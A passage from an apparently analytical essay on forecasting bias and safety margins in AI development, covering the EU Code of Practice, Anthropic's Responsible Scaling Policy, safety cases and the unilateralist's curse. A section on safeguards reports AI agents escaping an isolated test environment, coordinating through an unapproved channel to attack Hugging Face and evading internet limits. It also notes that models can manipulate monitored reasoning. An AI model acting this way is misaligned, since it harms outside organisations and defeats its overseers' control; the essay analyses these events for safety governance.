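OpenAI's forecasts about its own systems are closer to the situation Kahneman and Tversky had in mind. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the first goal on time.

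OpenAI defined the "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also judged whether its own system met this definition. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. A strict judge might therefore have decided that the system did not meet the definition, but OpenAI's systems had clearly advanced a long way in the direction it predicted.

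Some of the other evidence measures activity more than progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its human researchers worked, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown and that research as a whole probably won't speed up in proportion to these figures. It also says many of its staff have the impression that AI is making their research meaningfully faster.

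Such impressions can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought they had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tools increased it by 19 per cent.

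The slowdown may already be out of date. In a second experiment, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The newer experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps, but it doesn't change the earlier finding that people can finish a piece of work and still be wrong about whether a tool made them faster or slower.

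### How well safeguards hold

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had made it public on 16 July.

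OpenAI then shut down the service its agents had been training on, and restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, expanded its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But the Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run still got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

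Anthropic had a similar failure. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests, which went back to April, had been set up wrongly. Anthropic said in August that it had halted its external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Whereas planners in a railway overrun underestimate a cost they know will arise, the developers in these incidents seem to have assumed that the environment was isolated. An estimate of the possible harm to outsiders based on that assumption would have been close to zero, even after adding 50 per cent for optimism. The correction that Ord and colleagues propose for a flawed analysis is more useful here, because it means asking how likely it is that the environment is not isolated and what the agents could do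 if it isn't.

An agent trying to score well on a test may also look for gaps in its environment, so breaches can become more likely as agents become more capable, even if the environment stays the same. AI companies monitor for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, and Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning or complete some complicated tasks without writing any. A failure rate measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

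Restricting one model can also have less effect than it appears to. On 7 August OpenAI placed further limits on GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The restrictions may have made the work safer, but they hardly reduced how much of it was done.

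The incidents show that confidence in isolation was sometimes too high, but not how often, because the companies did not say how many tests stayed isolated. Ten failures in 1,000 tests would be a rate of 1 per cent, while ten in a million would be 0.001 per cent. The count of failures may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that another group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

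Developers have judged some other risks cautiously. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether AI models from that period helped beginners with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The main measure was whether they completed a core series of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group did.

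The groups differed by one person, four against five. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on this measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6 times.

The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent biologists, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's caution was a mistake. Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out a serious danger, and the trial's range, which reaches 2.6, doesn't rule one out either. The trial also provides little evidence about experts or the stronger models released since. It is mainly useful here as a reminder that developers can overestimate a risk, which a list of incidents wouldn't reveal.

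### Why there is no uplift for alignment

These cases do not support a single correction for optimism in AI. OpenAI abandoned its alignment plan, but Anthropic met most of its short-term goals. One group of forecasters expected too little progress and another expected too much. The isolation failures are worrying, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of successes.

Researchers have sometimes been too pessimistic about alignment. Leike told Filan that when he began working on training AI from human feedback, he thought there was a reasonable chance it wouldn't work in time to be useful. It worked well enough that people preferred a small language model trained this way to a model 100 times larger trained without it. Leike did not think the method would be enough for superintelligence, but a fair record of forecasts in alignment would include this success as well as the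 disbanded team.

Alignment has no completed projects yet that planners could use as a reference class. Records from drug development, computer security or large software projects would lead to different estimates, and a planner could not tell which field was most like alignment.

It may not be obvious when an alignment project is finished. Some researchers now think most of the alignment problem is solved, but Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* disputes this. Leike said one of his greatest worries was that nobody would know how well aligned a system was. He imagined a company that is fairly sure its new model is safe, while a few experts remain concerned. Each week, the experts' tests are inconclusive and the delay costs the company a great deal of money. Such a company could declare the work complete on schedule by accepting weaker evidence, and the record would show no overrun.

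Developers could make the record more useful by publishing the probability they give to each goal, deciding in advance what counts as success, and reporting how many safeguards held as well as how many failed. Anthropic already does part of this by attaching "high" or "moderate" confidence to its goals. Until many more results are available, safety researchers have good grounds for distrusting a confident schedule but can't work out what percentage to add to it.

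### When the least worried developer decides

Several developers acting separately can take too much risk even if their judgements are right on average. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The member who rates the action most highly is the most likely to take it, and has probably overestimated its value. The optimizer's curse is similar, but it involves one person choosing among several options rather than several people judging the same one.

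Suppose that five companies could each release the same kind of AI system, and that releasing it would do more harm than good, with a net value of −10. Each company estimates this value independently. The estimates average −10, but they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A company releases the system if its own estimate is above zero, which is one standard deviation too high. The chance of this is about 16 per cent for a single company, but it grows with the number of companies:

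| Companies able to release the system | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

With five companies, a harmful release is more likely than not, even though most of the companies would probably judge it correctly. Correcting each company's forecast for the planning fallacy wouldn't help, because the forecasts aren't biased on average.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks, for example by sharing their evidence or following a majority vote. If the five companies released the system only when at least three favoured it, the chance of release would fall from 58 to about 3 per cent.

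If the companies can't vote, each can require a higher estimate before it releases the system. If each of the five releases it only when its own estimate is above 8, the chance of a harmful release falls to about 17 per cent, close to the chance with a single company. If the system were beneficial, with a true value of +10, there would still be about a 99 per cent chance that at least one company released it.

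But the higher bar works only if the others adopt it too. If one company requires an estimate of 8 and the other four require only zero, the chance of a harmful release is 52 per cent, hardly better than before. Anthropic makes a related argument for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety standards whatever its competitors do. If careful developers pause while others continue, it says, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. That argument is mainly about competition, which gives companies a reason to release a system despite doubts, whereas the unilateralist's curse would operate even if none of them stood to gain.

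The example probably exaggerates the effect for real developers, because their errors are not independent. They read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and use similar tests. If all five companies made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 per cent, as it is for one. However, a majority vote among them would not correct an error they all shared.

The bias reverses, towards excessive caution, when every member of a group has to agree. If the five companies needed a unanimous vote to release a system with a true value of +10, each would have an 84 per cent chance of voting in favour, but all five would do so only 42 per cent of the time. At present, an AI developer can usually release a system without its competitors' consent, while an industry-wide pause needs all of them to take part, so both outcomes depend on the least worried developer.

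## How AI developers and regulators set margins

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how cautious to be, but many of those selling in the European Union have agreed to leave a safety margin for "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The commitment is in Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

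For each of these risks, a developer normally defines tiers of capability that it can measure, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then estimates the risk, applies a margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The margin must take account of:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model after the assessment;
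- limits of the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation (testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do) or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- safeguards that might fail because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

Allowing for historical accuracy means taking the outside view. Suppose a developer tested ten earlier models before release and again a year later, when users had found better ways to use them. When it divides each model's later score by its earlier one, the median ratio is 1.2, the eighth smallest is 1.4 and the ninth is 1.6. A new model scores 40 per cent on the same test, and the dangerous tier begins at 60 per cent.

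Correcting for the typical error raises the score to 48 per cent, which is still below the tier. But if the developer will accept only a one-in-five chance that the later score exceeds its estimate, it has to use the ninth ratio. As in the library example, the eighth is not cautious enough with only ten past cases. The ninth ratio gives an estimate of 64 per cent, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the dangerous tier.

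The Code mentions historical accuracy only as an example of what to consider, and it requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" without prescribing a size. Developers may also describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of giving a probability, which makes it hard to tell how far the risk is from "unacceptable" or whether that distance has shrunk since last year.

Setting a single percentage margin for every AI risk would be arbitrary at this stage. Aviation rules can specify a factor of 1.5 because manufacturers know a great deal about the loads on a wing, but nobody yet knows as much about how an AI model's score on a biology test relates to the chance of an attack.

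The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The only step it bases on this principle is that developers should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, which produces a forecast rather than a worst-case assumption.

Developers can also deal with under-elicitation by testing models better, which reduces the error that the margin has to cover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use up-to-date methods that match what potential misusers could do, for example by giving the model tools, extra training or more computing power. The practices it lists include reporting results for five attempts at a task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20 per cent of them has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵)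 of succeeding at least once in five. A developer that tests this way needs a smaller margin for under-elicitation than one that lets the model try only once.

### What the regulator can see

A developer has to describe its margins in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, give details of the margins and state what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 working days late, but the developer must still send the Measure 7.2 information without delay.

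The public may never see the margins, because developers need to publish only a summary of each report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms but need not give the margins. Outsiders may therefore be unable to compare companies' margins.

Developers don't have to sign the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

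The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls. The Commission can therefore ask a developer how it chose its margin. But because no size is prescribed, the Commission would need the expertise to show that the margin was inappropriate for that particular risk.

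The safety chapter's lead drafters worried about this. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed this threshold within a few years.

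The Code could eventually produce the record of forecasts that alignment lacks. Signatories must estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy to help developers comply, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of this estimate. If developers' estimates were accurate, about 80 per cent of the models should arrive between the 10th and 90th percentile dates. If many arrived before the 10th percentile date, the AI Office would have grounds to demand earlier preparations.

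METR's sample policy defines one dangerous tier quite precisely, as the ability to solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours, but METR did not suggest a number for the safety margin. The passage on margins mostly follows the wording of the Code, so a developer that copied it would still have to decide how far below that tier to stop.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

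Anthropic (2023) set a numerical margin in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the company's existing security measures.

A developer could break such a promise by accident, because models improve during training and thorough tests take time. Anthropic therefore aimed to design tests that would give a warning well before a model became dangerous, leaving a sixfold "safety buffer" in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. Anthropic planned to repeat the tests every time effective compute grew fourfold.

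Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the tests give a warning from 100 units upwards. In the worst case, Anthropic would test at 99 units and get no warning, then test again at 396 units and get one. It could still increase effective compute by about half before reaching 600. The policy relied on this margin to let training continue safely while the tests were under way.

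Under-elicitation can use up that distance. If the testers bring out too little of the model's ability, a warning might appear only at 200 units or above. A test at 199 units would then give no warning, and the next test, at 796, would come well past the danger point of 600. If the tests are equally likely to fall at any point in the fourfold cycle (on a logarithmic scale), the model will pass 600 units before a warning about one time in five.

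More frequent tests would leave more room for under-elicitation. METR suggests a twofold increase in effective compute as one possible trigger for lighter tests. If these were as sensitive as Anthropic's tests, a developer with a sixfold buffer would get a warning in time even if under-elicitation delayed it to almost 300 units. With tests at every fourfold increase, the limit is 150 units.

Anthropic also planned to test every three months for improvements made after the main training, such as better tools. In 2024 it lengthened this interval to six months. If such improvements increased effective compute by 10 per cent each month, they would add 33 per cent in three months and 77 per cent in six. But testers with more time for each round may bring out more of a model's ability, so the longer interval alone doesn't show that the margin became less safe.

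Anthropic could not measure whether it had met its target of a sixfold buffer. That would have required knowing how much effective compute makes a model dangerous, and Anthropic did not think anyone had built a dangerous model yet. The company also acknowledged that nobody could put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

The policy did specify what to do if the buffer turned out to be wrong. If a warning came much too early, Anthropic would confirm that the model was not close to the next level, write new tests and continue. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately restrict access to it and consider deleting it. Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's abilities before training. Comparing these forecasts with the test results would have helped it choose a better buffer, but the policy described the forecasts only as information for people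 such as executives and board members.

Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, uses a "strong argument" standard. An argument can include more evidence than a ratio of computing power, such as evidence about safeguards, but it is harder to check. An outsider with access to the records could tell whether a company had tested at every fourfold increase in computing power, whereas two experts can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is strong.

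### When nobody can rule out the danger

Developers can also be cautious when deciding which level a model has reached. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. METR describes both decisions, and a similar one by Google about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as precautionary.

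Such a decision reverses the burden of proof, because the developer applies the safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model is not dangerous. This could be a safety margin or a worst-case assumption, depending on how much evidence the developer would need to rule out the danger.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times as bad for a developer as the burden of using them. If the safeguards always work, they are worth using whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent should use them, even though the model is probably harmless. This margin is based on how bad each kind of error would be. A developer that would use the same safeguards at 0.1 per cent, or at any probability above zero, is making a worst-case assumption.

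In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI acted as if their models had the dangerous ability, which is the worst case for that question. But they released the models, so they did not also assume that the safeguards would fail. They left room, at least in principle, for new evidence to change the classification. Under METR's sample policy, a new model that does about as well as these three on biology tests counts as dangerous unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. The trial with 153 beginners is evidence of this kind, although it was too small to settle the question for the models it tested.

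A drawback of METR's rule is that the scores of the three models become the threshold for later ones, although the three models' developers had not established that those scores were dangerous. The threshold may therefore already include a margin. A developer that sets its own warning level well below it would then be adding a second margin for the same uncertainty.

On 7 August 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking and restricted its own work with the model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it. The August decision was a sensible margin because it put stricter controls in place while OpenAI was still uncertain. Once OpenAI had confirmed the danger, the classification no longer included a margin, so any further caution had to come from the safeguards.

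One correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are correct. To find out, developers would have to record each time they couldn't rule out a danger and what they later learned about it. If 19 out of 20 precautionary decisions proved unnecessary, that might still be a good record if a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but not if it does only five times as much.

### The planning fallacy on a safety checklist

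A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes the planning fallacy in a checklist of possible weaknesses in such arguments. The paper recommends that developers check that they have allowed enough time and resources to fill any gaps in the safety case, "based on a realistic reference class". In its example, a developer consults safety engineers at another company and then doubles its estimate of the time needed to validate a method of scoring tests.

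This item concerns how long the argument takes to finish, not how dangerous the system is. A schedule that is too short becomes a safety problem if the company accepts a weak argument rather than miss its release date. One other company is a very small reference class, but asking it is better than relying on the inside view alone.

The item on overconfidence is more directly relevant to safety. The developer reassesses its confidence in its own test because similar tests have failed to reveal what models can do. This is the correction for historical accuracy that the EU Code mentions.

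Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of a safety case. They took a small piece of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Its conclusion depended on all seven of its parts. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the parts are independent, an argument with 50 of them would require about 99.9 per cent confidence in each.

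By the same arithmetic, moderate doubts add up quickly. One claim in the argument is that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day, and another is that the company will take the system offline within a day if the safety case fails. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave three such claims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43 per cent. If they may be related, the doubts of 40, 10 and 20 per cent add up to at most a 70 per cent chance that any of them fails, so the chance that all three hold is at least 30 per cent.

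These figures are a strong reason to distrust a long argument in which every step is "very likely". Safety cases can still be useful, because a developer can support the same conclusion with several independent arguments. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility but do not calculate how much it would help.

Some researchers expect developers to judge their own systems too favourably, because the people writing a safety case want to show that the system is safe. They recommend having other people look for flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. That is optimistic, since two biases of unknown size cancel exactly only by luck. Outside critics are more useful for finding specific mistakes than for cancelling bias. In one review of a missile defence system, for example, outsiders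 discovered that it could launch a missile by accident.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend imagining that the safety case has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Students who wrote pessimistic scenarios about their own assignments still made optimistic forecasts, so this exercise may not make a developer's overall estimate much less optimistic. But it can reveal a gap that the developer can fix.

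Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a language model to act as a panel of experts and estimate the probability of each doubt about the safety case. The panel's estimate was 67 per cent for the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. The method did well on 100 questions from a forecasting website, where the researchers could compare its answers with what happened, but they had no such check for the doubts about the safety case.

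In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making safety cases for training runs as well. These have to rely more on forecasts, because the developer cannot test the finished model before training it. Past errors in such forecasts would be especially relevant evidence, as would the occasions in 2026 when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments.

### How the companies' policies score

Company policies share some cautious commitments, though many of them are vague. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests, schedules for testing, and conditions for halting development or release.

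In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports overall scores from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

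| Part of the policy | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Safety margins are mainly part of risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best practices combined score only 39 per cent. Nobody can calculate a company's margin unless the company has defined how much risk it would accept, and no company scored as much as 25 per cent for defining this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

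Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. In spaceflight, such risks were often several times as large as the known ones. So a company that considers only a few familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, probably needs a larger safety margin.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the standard used for the scoring. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's, have since changed. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the policies lacked in 2025 than of how safe each company is today.

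Legal penalties could make companies' safety policies more reliable but also less ambitious. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to a million dollars when a large developer violates its own safety policy. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a sixfold buffer than a promise to take "appropriate" caution, so the law may encourage companies to avoid numbers unless it also sets minimum standards.

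### What one company can promise

Developers reply that competition limits how much caution any one of them can promise. Anthropic was less worried about this in 2023. It promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

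At the time, Anthropic also assessed the danger of its models as if no other advanced AI systems existed, because comparing them with competitors' models could start a "race to the bottom". It has since argued that if a careful company pauses, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development.

This is a serious argument against a company pausing alone. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model a month later, the pause may delay the harm by only a month, and the company that pauses may lose money and influence it could have used to reduce the danger. But the argument is weaker if the rival is far behind or would also slow down once the leader did.

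Comparing risks with those of rivals can also lower every company's standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors. Suppose each company will release a model if it is at most 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After ten such releases, the risk could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as high as at the start, although no single increase looked large.

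Shared rules such as the EU's reduce this problem, because a company loses less by being cautious when its competitors have to be cautious too. They work best if the regulator holds every developer to a similar standard, which is hard while each one chooses its own margin and reports it privately.

Competition may justify accepting a smaller margin, but not lowering the estimate of the risk. A company can correct its estimate for past errors, state the margin it would like, and say how much of that margin it is giving up to keep pace with others. If it lowers the estimate instead, the board and the regulator can't see what risk they are accepting. Edinburgh's councillors had a similar problem when the tram company dropped the uplift from its budget.
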